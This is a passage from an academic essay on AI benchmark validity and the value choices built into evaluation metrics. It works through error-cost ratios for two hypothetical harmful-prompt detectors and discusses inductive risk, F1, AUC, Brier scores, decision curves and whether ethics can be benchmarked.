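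Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept that, with the data typically available, models often predict life outcomes better than chance, but their overall accuracy is very likely to be low, especially for young people and marginalised groups. They reject the stronger claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

Even this narrower claim isn't enough for the minister to make a decision. Suppose a city has 100 tutoring places for 1,000 children, of whom 200 will otherwise fall badly behind. A lottery would give places to about 20 of those 200, and a weak predictive model might raise that to 40. The model looks worth using if the alternative is a lottery, but not if teachers would have picked out 60. If the city used the predictions to take children into care, being wrong about 60 families in every 100 would be intolerable. The model's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a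 low R² cannot by itself justify either using such predictions or banning them.

### How often developers give the argument

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They filtered about 46,000 papers by keyword and with the help of a language model, then divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers claimed, and even a developer's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. About 71 papers (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers readers could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

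Many of the gaps appear before any testing begins. About a fifth of the papers did not define the property they claimed to measure. Among those that did, nearly half used a contested definition. This was especially common among alignment benchmarks, which had targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues take GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems, as a worked example. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, though models have done noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they had trained on the old ones. They are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. GSM8K scores therefore support the first conclusion better than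 the second, as Kane's account would lead one to expect.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that buyers see most often. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. These limits don't justify the practice as a whole, because papers that passed review at leading conferences ought to be among the better documented.

### What tests with the same label have in common

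A test can be good even if the paper presenting it lacks a validity argument. Psychologists can check a test's validity by comparing its results with those of other tests. Two tests of the same property should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

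Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Among bias tests, for instance, many correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one might be near the bottom of another. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those from other reasoning tests, which gives little reason to think the two labels refer to separate abilities.

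The form of a test often mattered more than its subject. In BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the gender items agreed better with the race items than with the gender items of other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified tests only by whether a language model grades them, a shared label no longer predicted greater agreement.

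BBQ also shows how a misleading label could affect a decision. One item describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the text implies. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model, so a buyer who reads a rising BBQ score as a sign of falling bias may be seeing better reasoning instead.

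Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. "Bias" and "safety" may each cover several distinct things, just as the Apgar score for a newborn's condition adds up five signs that need not go together. The study also did not correct for a general ability that might raise scores on every test and could explain some of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge scores. Still, if "bias" covers several things, a developer who reports one bias score should say which of them it measures.

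Correlations between whole benchmarks can also miss faults that show up in single items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a simple deduction test from bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, that asks, for example, which animal a wolf called Emily fears. In its analysis of models' answers, about 1,000 items fell into three clusters that matched the correct answers: sheep, wolf, and mouse or cat. Success apparently depended partly on which animal a model tended to name, which average accuracy would not show.

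### Two tests of validity that disagree

Statistical checks can also give conflicting answers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything beyond general skill at tests. It analyzes them alongside eight others from a public leaderboard. The main analyses used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve.

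One check used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among scores. Under a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the data supported only one such factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. For the other check, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their simple average or a summary with three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%, a small improvement but larger than chance would explain. The improvement reversed under tree-based learners, which fitted the data less well.

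Zhu presents these as opposite findings about the same benchmarks and concludes that anyone claiming validity should name the test that supports the claim. The findings conflict less than Zhu implies. The three-factor summary also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, which is evidence that the twelve together reflect more than one ability. This leaves open whether the economic benchmarks measure something special. Zhu acknowledges that answering this would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, or comparing them with an outside measure of professional work.

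The average is good enough for a buyer who wants a general impression of the models, but a buyer who wants to know which model will do a bookkeeper's job can't learn this from either check. Calling the economic benchmarks "valid" would therefore be of little use to either buyer without saying what they are valid for.

### Whether fast-moving tests can bear the cost

School examiners can spend years validating a test that they will use for decades, but AI benchmarks age much faster. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too close together for the test to separate them well. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already highly saturated. A developer might reasonably ask why anyone should spend a year on a validity argument for a test that will be useless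 in two years. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that their framework places substantial demands on researchers.

The best reply is that stronger claims need more validation. A developer who says only that one model beat another on a given set of problems has to meet the generalization conditions and little else. Someone who claims that a model reasons, or that a hospital should buy it, has to show much more, but can avoid that work by claiming less. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. They ask developers to explain the items they skip, which takes far less time than satisfying them.

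Sharing data also reduces the work required. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end chip, but they have published their data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing tests it resembles. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds that every test run already produces answers to individual items, which evaluators usually throw away. It concedes that collecting these answers in one archive would take sustained work.

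These replies are convincing for developers but less so for users. A hospital cannot find out whether a model trained on the test items, and it usually had no part in designing the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka respond that the people who build a benchmark should design it with its users' conclusions in mind and document their choices. Until benchmark builders do this, a user who cannot check the conditions has good reason to draw more limited conclusions from the score.

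### Whether the argument disguises value choices

A more troubling objection is that a validity argument can make a value choice look technical. The table of conditions lists "the rule reflects utility" a few lines below "the items are independent draws from one distribution", which suggests that a statistician could certify both. A company could fill in the form with its own estimate of utility and present the result as a validated decision. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 100 critical studies and found support for the view that no benchmark is neutral, because all of them mix technical and normative decisions. It also points out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Officials may therefore have to judge validity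 arguments that rest on value choices they did not make.

Defenders can answer that the value choice was already there, and that writing it down makes it easier to attack. The employee who objected to detector B could say that she rejects the utility condition. Given only a recall of 95%, she would first have had to work out what the company was assuming. Freiesleben and Zezulka also acknowledge that even a factual conclusion from the Fragile Families scores carries inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Governments that wrongly believe lives are hard to predict may give up policies that would have worked, while governments that wrongly believe the opposite may waste money and harm the people they meant to help. They write that weighing these risks inevitably involves value judgements.

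This answer leaves much open, as their own conclusion shows. They find it reasonable, given the balance of costs and benefits, to treat the contest as an important caveat for anyone designing policies around such predictions. That may well be right, but they do not say how large they think the costs are, or whether the families in the survey would weigh them the same way. The formula M(F) ∧ A → I requires somebody to state the value premise, but it contains no rule about who may choose that premise or how to settle disputes about it.

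## The case that metrics should express the cost of errors

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a rule for supplying the value premise that a validity argument leaves open. The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is found by multiplying the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. People who apply this rule to AI evaluation hold that a metric gives someone a reason to act only if it tracks the expected consequences of using the system. They think the company should decide how bad a missed harmful prompt is compared with a false alarm, then score both detectors accordingly.

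### How sure is sure enough

The argument began in the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argues that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require far more certainty than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes inductive risk. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applies the argument to software with an example that Sterkenburg recounts in *Values in Machine Learning*. A program that recognises human shapes may be accurate enough to switch on an office light but not to keep a self-driving car from hitting people.

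Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000. A vet who thinks infecting a monkey is 100 times as bad as leaving it unvaccinated should vaccinate, because the expected harm of the injection is about a tenth of the expected harm of withholding it. A doctor who thinks infecting a child is 10,000 times as bad as leaving the child unvaccinated should refuse. Both can use the same probability, but a scientist who only declared the vaccine "safe" would have served the doctor badly.

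Rudner had already considered this idea. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 1,000, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. This doesn't quite follow, since the scientist could report a range and explain how uncertain it is. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

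Douglas makes a stronger reply to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that scientists take risks on other people's behalf well before they have a probability to report. Her main case is a dioxin study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and that became central to the regulation of these chemicals. Pathologists re-examined the study's rat liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not readily agree and resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its regulation after their recount.

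A pathologist who treats every borderline growth in rats as harmless will miss some cancers, which may leave the public underprotected, while treating them all as cancerous will raise false alarms, which may burden industry with needless rules. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but the two higher doses left signs of liver damage that the pathologists could recognise. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. Douglas argues that without larger studies, the pathologists have to consider which mistake would be worse.

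### What each detector costs

The company's choice between its two detectors involves the same pair of errors. Let *π* be the base rate, the share of prompts that are harmful. Let *m* be the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it flags. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs *r* units, the expected cost per prompt is

*π* × *m* × *r* + (1 − *π*) × *f*

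The error-cost ratio *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. On the 1,000 test prompts, A misses 40 and raises 9 false alarms, for a total cost of 40*r* + 9. B misses 5 and raises 90 false alarms, for a total of 5*r* + 90. The totals are equal when 35*r* = 81, so B is better when a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

A tenth of the test prompts were harmful. A company has good reason to include that many, because it cannot measure recall on a handful of examples, but its customers may send a far smaller share. Suppose the true share is 1 in 1,000 and both detectors keep their error rates. In a million prompts, A misses 400 and raises 9,990 false alarms, while B misses 50 and raises 99,900. B prevents 350 more misses but raises 89,910 more false alarms, so it is better only if *r* is above about 257. If each false alarm wastes a minute of somebody's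 time, B is better only if a miss is as bad as wasting more than four hours.

The company could also block nothing or block everything, and the same arithmetic shows when each option is cheapest.

| Cheapest option | Values of *r* if 1 prompt in 10 is harmful | Values of *r* if 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | below 0.15 | below 17 |
| Install A | 0.15 to 2.3 | 17 to 257 |
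| Install B | 2.3 to 162 | 257 to about 18,000 |
| Block everything | above 162 | above about 18,000 |

A company that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would choose B based on the test set. In service, it would do better with no detector, even though neither the detectors nor the company's values have changed. Unless one detector makes fewer errors of both kinds, as detector C did, choosing between them requires both an error-cost ratio and a base rate.

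*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) argues that the costs of errors matter even earlier, when engineers train a classifier. Suppose a bank wants a program to sort loan applicants into low and high risk. During training, its engineers will assign a high cost to wrongful acceptances if the bank mostly fears bad loans, or to wrongful rejections if it mostly fears losing good customers. The same training data then produce different programs. Engineers who give both errors the same cost end up minimising the number of mistakes.

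Karaca nevertheless wants to keep social values out of measuring how well a program's outputs fit the test data. In Karaca's view, this measurement is purely epistemic, meaning that it concerns only what is true, while judging whether the fit is good enough for a particular use is normative. The division is useful, and Karaca accepts that values influence the choice of test data, but Douglas's slides show how values can also affect the labels.

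Suppose 20 of the 900 prompts labelled harmless were borderline, and A flagged 2 of them while B flagged 15. If cautious reviewers relabel all 20 as harmful, A has 58 misses and 7 false alarms, while B has 10 misses and 75 false alarms. The break-even ratio drops from 2.3 to 1.4, although neither detector's behaviour has changed. Anyone who uses the new figure has to accept the reviewers' view of borderline cases as well as the company's view of costs.

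### The ratios behind accuracy, F1 and AUC

Anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy has set *r* at 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that in criminal sentencing this would make a wrongful imprisonment as bad as a wrongful release, which conflicts with most legal and ethical traditions. The paper also reports a survey that used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the general machine learning conference and the fairness conference, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers used accuracy. At the health conference, the most common metric was the area under the curve, discussed below. The language model may have misread some papers, but only a great many errors would overturn the finding that accuracy is the usual choice.

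F1 also contains an error-cost ratio, which is harder to see. If a test has *P* harmful prompts and a detector's F1 score is *F*, the definition of F1 rearranges to

*F* × false alarms + (2 − *F*) × misses = 2*P*(1 − *F*)

At an F1 score of *F*, one additional miss therefore counts as much as (2 − *F*)/*F* additional false alarms. This ratio is close to 1 near a perfect score, 2 at B's test-set score of 0.67, and 19 at a score of 0.1. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, B's F1 score drops to about 0.02 and the ratio rises to about 106. F1 thus gives a miss more weight when the detector's score is lower, though a missed prompt does the same harm whichever detector misses it.

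Karaca recommends F1 when one class is much rarer than the other, and regards the reasons as purely epistemic. F1 does reveal that a detector that never flags anything is useless, even when its accuracy is high. But someone who adopts F1 also adopts its sliding ratio between the two kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect that ratio to reflect how harmful it is to miss a tumour or a harmful prompt.

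The third common metric, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does not require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless ones flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the program gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. If A and B are one program with two cut-offs, and straight lines join their points to the corners of the plot, the AUC is about 0.95. Because the AUC describes the program across all cut-offs, the company cannot use it to choose one. The AUC is also the same whether harmful prompts are 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, even though in the second case 94% of A's flags and 99% of B's are false alarms.

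Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, found a more serious fault with AUC. As Flores and colleagues explain it, if a program's scores are accurate probabilities, its AUC reflects its expected cost averaged over many error-cost ratios, and the program's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets. Comparing two cancer tests by AUC therefore means weighing a missed cancer differently for each test, though a hospital's view of how bad that error is should not depend on which test it is evaluating.

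Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri reply in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the metric does have a consistent meaning. It suits at least one kind of decision. Suppose a hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds and gives them to the patients with the highest scores. The cut-off depends on how many beds are free, so if that number varies from day to day, the hospital wants a program that ranks patients well at many cut-offs. Flores and colleagues consider AUC appropriate here, but object to its use where each case is decided separately, as when a chatbot blocks one prompt without having to let another through. Hand's criticism therefore applies fully to detectors like A and B, but much less to the allocation of scarce beds.

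### Scores for a range of costs

Doctors who evaluate medical tests have a metric with an explicit cost ratio. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which asks how likely a disease must be before a patient would want treatment. Call that probability *t*. A patient who would accept treatment at a 10% risk but not at 9% is treating a missed disease as about nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because *r* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. For *n* patients, the net benefit of a test is

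(true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

When *r* is 9, detector A has a net benefit of 59 caught prompts per 1,000 on the test set, and B has 85. When only 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, both figures are negative, so the company would be better off with no detector. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit against *t*, so people who disagree about the costs can each read off the result at their own value of *t*. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit and expected cost rank classifiers in the same order at any single value of *t*.

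Sometimes a developer needs one number before anyone has settled on a ratio of error costs. Proper scoring rules can provide one. They score the probabilities a program produces, and a program gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates. The simplest is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), where lower is better. A harmless prompt given an 80% probability of being harmful adds 0.64 to the total before averaging.

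The Brier score is also proportional to the expected cost of errors, averaged evenly over all values of *c* = 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. The value of *c* runs from 0, where only misses matter, to 1, where only false alarms do. The average uses *c* as the cut-off for flagging a prompt, which is the best choice if the program's probabilities are right. In that case, someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag every prompt that is at least 10% likely to be harmful. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, is a similar average with more weight on the extremes, where one error is far worse than the other.

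An even average over all ratios isn't neutral, because half of it covers cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, which few people would believe about cancer or weapons. For a company that puts *r* between 10 and 100, the relevant values of *c* run from about 0.01 to 0.09 and make up only 8% of the average. In 2017 Melissa Assel, Vickers and a colleague criticised the Brier score for this reason. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a range the user considers plausible.

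The narrower average can reverse a ranking. Doctors sometimes offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, but guidelines disagree on whether the threshold should be a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. These thresholds imply that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is between 32 and 59 times as bad as treating one who won't. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models on data from a US screening consortium. One of them, which they had trained with 2% as its internal threshold, had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But between 1.66% and 3%, its average cost was about 18% lower than theirs. This was one dataset, and a model trained for 2% can be expected to do well near 2%. Still, a clinic that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model with the lowest average cost over the range of thresholds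 in the guidelines.

### When nobody knows the costs

The tamoxifen case involves two possible decisions, both debated in medicine for decades. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, cannot say how much harm its errors will do, because it does not know whether a customer will use it to draft birthday cards or check drug doses. The developer can apply Jeffrey's advice to scientists by reporting each kind of error separately and letting people who know the use judge the harm. The published results must then include more than a summary score, because a customer cannot work out from B's F1 score alone how many prompts B missed.

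Customers also need a less precise estimate of *r* than the objection suggests. With 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, managers whose estimates range from 20 to 200 would all choose A, so they can install it without agreeing on *r*. If their estimates range from 100 to 1,000, they only need to settle whether *r* is above or below the break-even figure of 257. They should also consider a range of base rates, since the base rate can change after installation, for example if people with bad intentions learn that the detector is easy to fool.

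Question-answering tests allow a similar calculation. Many give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. If one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another gets 70 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer 25, the first has higher accuracy. If the test deducts *k* marks for each wrong answer, the scores are 80 − 20*k* and 70 − 5*k*, and the second model scores higher when *k* exceeds two-thirds. For medical questions, many users would set *k* far higher. A developer who publishes the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers lets each user choose a penalty.

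The cost of errors is harder to measure in open-ended work. A long conversation about a divorce or a failing business can go wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance, and the errors differ too much to be simply counted and multiplied by a cost. Flores and colleagues cover only two-way decisions in their mathematics and leave even classifiers with several categories to future work. For much of what chatbots do, a detailed cost model would be a guess, and reporting a range of guesses would not improve it much.

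### Whose costs count

Karaca has engineers choose costs to suit the "inductive risk profile" of a system's intended users, meaning how much risk of error they can accept. In the bank example, the user is the bank, so although a wrongly rejected applicant may lose a house, this counts only to the extent that it costs the bank money. Likewise, the company loses money from false alarms when annoyed customers leave, but the victims of a missed harmful prompt may never have heard of the company. The company could therefore honestly set *r* at 1 even if the victims would set it at 1,000.

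In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the central question about whether AI systems serve human values is whether they are aligned "enough, for whom, and at what cost". He distinguishes the developers and companies on whose behalf a system acts from the people it affects. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) makes the related point that a slow, power-hungry model can top a leaderboard because the ranking ignores the delay and energy use that its users have to bear. The paper calls for leaderboards to report properties such as model size and energy efficiency, which would help buyers but not third parties.

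Averaging everyone's ratios is a natural compromise, but the result depends on which error is the unit. Suppose half the people affected think a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and half think it is five times as bad. If a false alarm is the unit, a miss counts as 3 on average, and B is the better detector on the original test set. If a miss is the unit, a false alarm counts as 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, or 0.6 on average. A miss is then about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better. The results differ because the first calculation assumes that a false alarm is equally bad for everybody, while the second assumes this of a miss.

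Flores and colleagues discuss a real case of this problem in prostate cancer screening. Men considering screening may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, such as erectile dysfunction. They therefore prefer to fix the cost of a missed cancer and let the cost of overtreatment vary by patient. This is reasonable when a miss means death and each patient decides for himself. It helps less when a company has to apply one detector to everyone, because its misses and false alarms often affect different people.

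### Wrongs without a price

Some people object to assigning costs to certain harms at all. They may say that no number of saved minutes could justify helping a stranger build a biological weapon, and that a company which enters such help in a table of costs has already made a moral mistake. Decision theorists can partly accommodate this objection by treating some limits as constraints. The company first excludes every detector that breaks a limit, such as a minimum recall of 90%, and then picks the one with the lowest cost from those that remain. That minimum excludes A but not B, whatever the value of *r*.

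Douglas describes a similar structure in research ethics. Scientists may not experiment on people without their consent, however valuable the results would be. That rule does not depend on the risk that the results are wrong, so it applies before anyone weighs one error against another.

A minimum recall is less absolute than a ban on such experiments. It allows one harmful prompt in ten to get through, and the only way to guarantee no misses is to block everything. Whoever set the minimum had to decide that 90% was enough and 99% was unnecessary, and presumably considered the extra false alarms that 99% would cause. The trade-off also depends on the base rate. If only one prompt in a million concerned biological weapons, insisting on B instead of A would mean about 257,000 more false alarms for each additional prompt caught. The company might gladly accept that for such weapons, but it would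 still be weighing false alarms against misses.

The objectors have a stronger case if they apply the constraint to what the company does rather than to its error rate. A company can refuse to sell a chatbot for a certain purpose, or to train it on certain material, without deciding how many mistakes are tolerable. But once it relies on a detector that sometimes fails, it has to trade off misses against false alarms.

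## The case that metrics contain ethical choices that must be defended

Critics who reject the idea that measurement is neutral argue that choosing a metric is an ethical and political act, because whoever picks the tasks, labels and metric decides what counts as success and whose losses appear in the results. A company that weighs missed prompts against false alarms, for example, has already decided that these are the two things worth counting, and the critics want it to defend that decision as well as the weights. A decision theorist would be satisfied with a number for how much worse one error is than the other, but the critics also want reasons that the people affected can examine and reject.

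### The value-free ideal and its critics

These critics reject the value-free ideal, an old standard for good science. Under this ideal, scientists may choose a research topic for moral reasons, and ethics committees may stop an experiment. But only epistemic values, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, should influence how scientists decide what the evidence supports. An engineer who followed the ideal would pick the most informative metric and leave ethical questions to whoever used the results.

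One objection rests on inductive risk. Another comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, who denies that anyone can cleanly separate epistemic values from political ones. Gabbrielle Johnson applies Longino's argument to machine learning and, as Sterkenburg explains, reads it in two ways. On the first reading, scientists need political reasons to choose between epistemic values. They usually favour theories that agree with accepted ones, but some feminist philosophers prefer novel theories because the accepted ones have made gender invisible. A preference for consistency then helps to keep things as they are, so it is no less political than a preference for novelty.

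On the second reading, an epistemic value can have political content in a particular setting. Johnson's example is a sleeping drug whose clinical trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard simplified the analysis and led women to take doses that were too high.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, though it notes that philosophers of science still debate it. The review by Eriksson and colleagues is weaker evidence of a consensus than its size suggests. They started from one critical paper, followed citations outward, and kept only work whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. Papers collected this way would probably deny that benchmarks are neutral, whatever most researchers believed.

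Sterkenburg also warns that the critics' claim can become trivial. If a choice is "value-laden" whenever values helped to cause it, then every choice in science is value-laden, because somebody wanted the research done. The claim becomes interesting when values serve as reasons for a choice. Following the philosopher Zina Ward, Sterkenburg separates the reasons that motivate people from the reasons that justify what they do. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care of the elderly because it will make him rich, even though there is a good case for the policy. Likewise, a developer may report recall because its product does well on it, and recall may still be the right metric for the job. Exposing the motive gives readers a reason to check the justification but doesn't refute it.

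### Words that describe and praise at once

Calling someone open-minded describes how they respond to evidence and also praises them for it. Philosophers call terms like "open-minded" and "healthy" thick concepts. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that "intelligent" is also a thick concept when it refers to something that comes in degrees, and that AI researchers can therefore learn from the long dispute over IQ tests.

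Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in 1905 to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties, so practical needs shaped what it measured. Later psychologists hoped to replace the everyday word "intelligence" with a statistical quantity. Charles Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and he used the letter *g* for the hidden factor behind this pattern. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about how many narrower abilities there are, and some have long worried that *g* varies with the set of tasks, which somebody has to choose before a statistician can extract a factor from the results.

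A defender of neutral measurement could answer that a word of praise can still have a neutral measure. "Strong" is usually a compliment, but people can agree on how much someone lifted whether or not they admire strength. This works because weightlifters have agreed on which lifts to count. If one woman can lift more and another can carry loads all day, who counts as stronger depends on which ability the speaker cares about. Comparisons of intelligence usually involve the same kind of choice. The argument from thick concepts is therefore a strong objection to the claim that a model is the most intelligent, but a weak one to the claim that it answered 84% of a given set of questions correctly.

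Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li identify three points at which values can enter a benchmark, one of which is the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, presents its average score on eight tasks as a measure of progress towards general-purpose understanding. HELM, a later benchmark for language models, selects tasks for their social importance, including the detection of toxic language. It reports several metrics for each task and describes its list as incomplete. HELM is no more neutral than SuperGLUE, but it explains the purpose of its selection, which makes the selection easier to dispute.

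Values also influence what researchers accept as evidence that a test measures what it should. Psychologists defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict school results, jobs and health, which they look at because people care about them. The maker of a toxicity test has to decide whose judgement the labels should match. If only Americans label the examples, a model may score well while missing insults that would be obvious in Nigeria or India.

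The third entry point is path dependence, where early choices make later alternatives harder to pursue. Leaderboards can make some research ideas harder to pursue, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that measurements can affect people in ways that make the measurements appear more accurate. If a school gives pupils with high IQ scores better teaching, those pupils will do better afterwards, and the test will appear to have predicted their success. Programs that sort photographs by gender learn fixed patterns for how men and women look. People who want these programs to classify them correctly may change their appearance, and later photographs will then fit the categories better. Researchers have studied how teachers' expectations affect pupils, but Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li present the gender example as a risk and do not measure how often it happens.

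### Whether a benchmark could measure ethics

Philosophers describe "ethical" as a thin concept because calling a decision ethical praises it but gives little information about what was decided. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is.

A benchmark needs correct answers, and some researchers have looked for them in moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one other person. The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked the public to make similar choices for self-driving cars, such as whether to spare the young or the old, or people of higher or lower social status. A developer could then score a car by how often it makes the choice most respondents preferred.

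LaCroix and Luccioni object that this score would measure agreement with opinion. If most respondents preferred to spare people of high status, a car could raise its score by sparing them, but the higher score wouldn't show that the car ought to do so. They add that dilemmas have no right answer, because philosophers construct them to bring out conflicts between moral theories.

LaCroix and Luccioni's more general objection concerns moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. They say that anyone who benchmarks ethics assumes realism, which philosophers dispute. If realism is false, there are no moral facts to put in the answer key. They consider the reply that unicorns don't exist either, yet a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras. They answer that the pictures are real and that people agree about what counts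 as a unicorn, whereas data about morality would be data about preferences or conventions. They accept that a benchmark of social conventions may be possible, but it would not measure ethics. They also argue that even if realism is true, no dataset can cover every situation a system may meet, and the rare ones may be the most dangerous.

This is a good argument against certifying a system as ethical, but it doesn't rule out more modest tests. Most moral questions are not dilemmas. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, but both condemn cheating a pensioner out of her savings. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that rival theories often recommend the same act. A developer could build a test from such cases. Helping to cheat the pensioner would be a serious failure according to every major theory, and people who reject moral realism also condemn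 fraud.

Rare situations are a problem for every kind of benchmark, and statisticians can calculate part of the resulting uncertainty. If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 random cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate on cases of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. It might still make close to 1,000 mistakes in a million such cases, and the test does not cover other kinds of cases. A failure on clear cases is therefore a good reason to reject a system, but a perfect score is only limited evidence in its favour.

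LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to ask how closely a system matches certain values, and whose values those are. Researchers can test the match if someone states the values, but the result will not show whether the values are good.

### Six assumptions behind an accuracy score

People can make ethical choices without mentioning ethics. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading language and computer vision conferences, published between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same source as the training data. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, 26 gave error bars or a similar measure of variation, and none analysed fairness between groups.

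Hutchinson and colleagues then identified six assumptions that someone would have to make to treat accuracy on a test set as a guide to how a system will behave among the people who use it. The last column of the table applies each assumption to detector B.

| Assumption | What the evaluator takes for granted | What this could hide about detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only the results of using the system matter | Poor treatment of the reviewers who labelled the prompts |
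| Abstractability from context | Inputs, outputs and correct answers represent the situation well enough | Users who learn to reword harmful requests |
| Input myopia | Once the system has produced an output, the input no longer matters | False alarms concentrated on people writing in a second language |
| Quantifiability | One scale can express every effect on every person | The difference between a wasted minute and a humiliation |
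| Equivalent failures | All mistakes are equally bad | The greater harm of a missed weapons request |
| Test data validity | The test data resemble real use | A much smaller share of harmful prompts in service |

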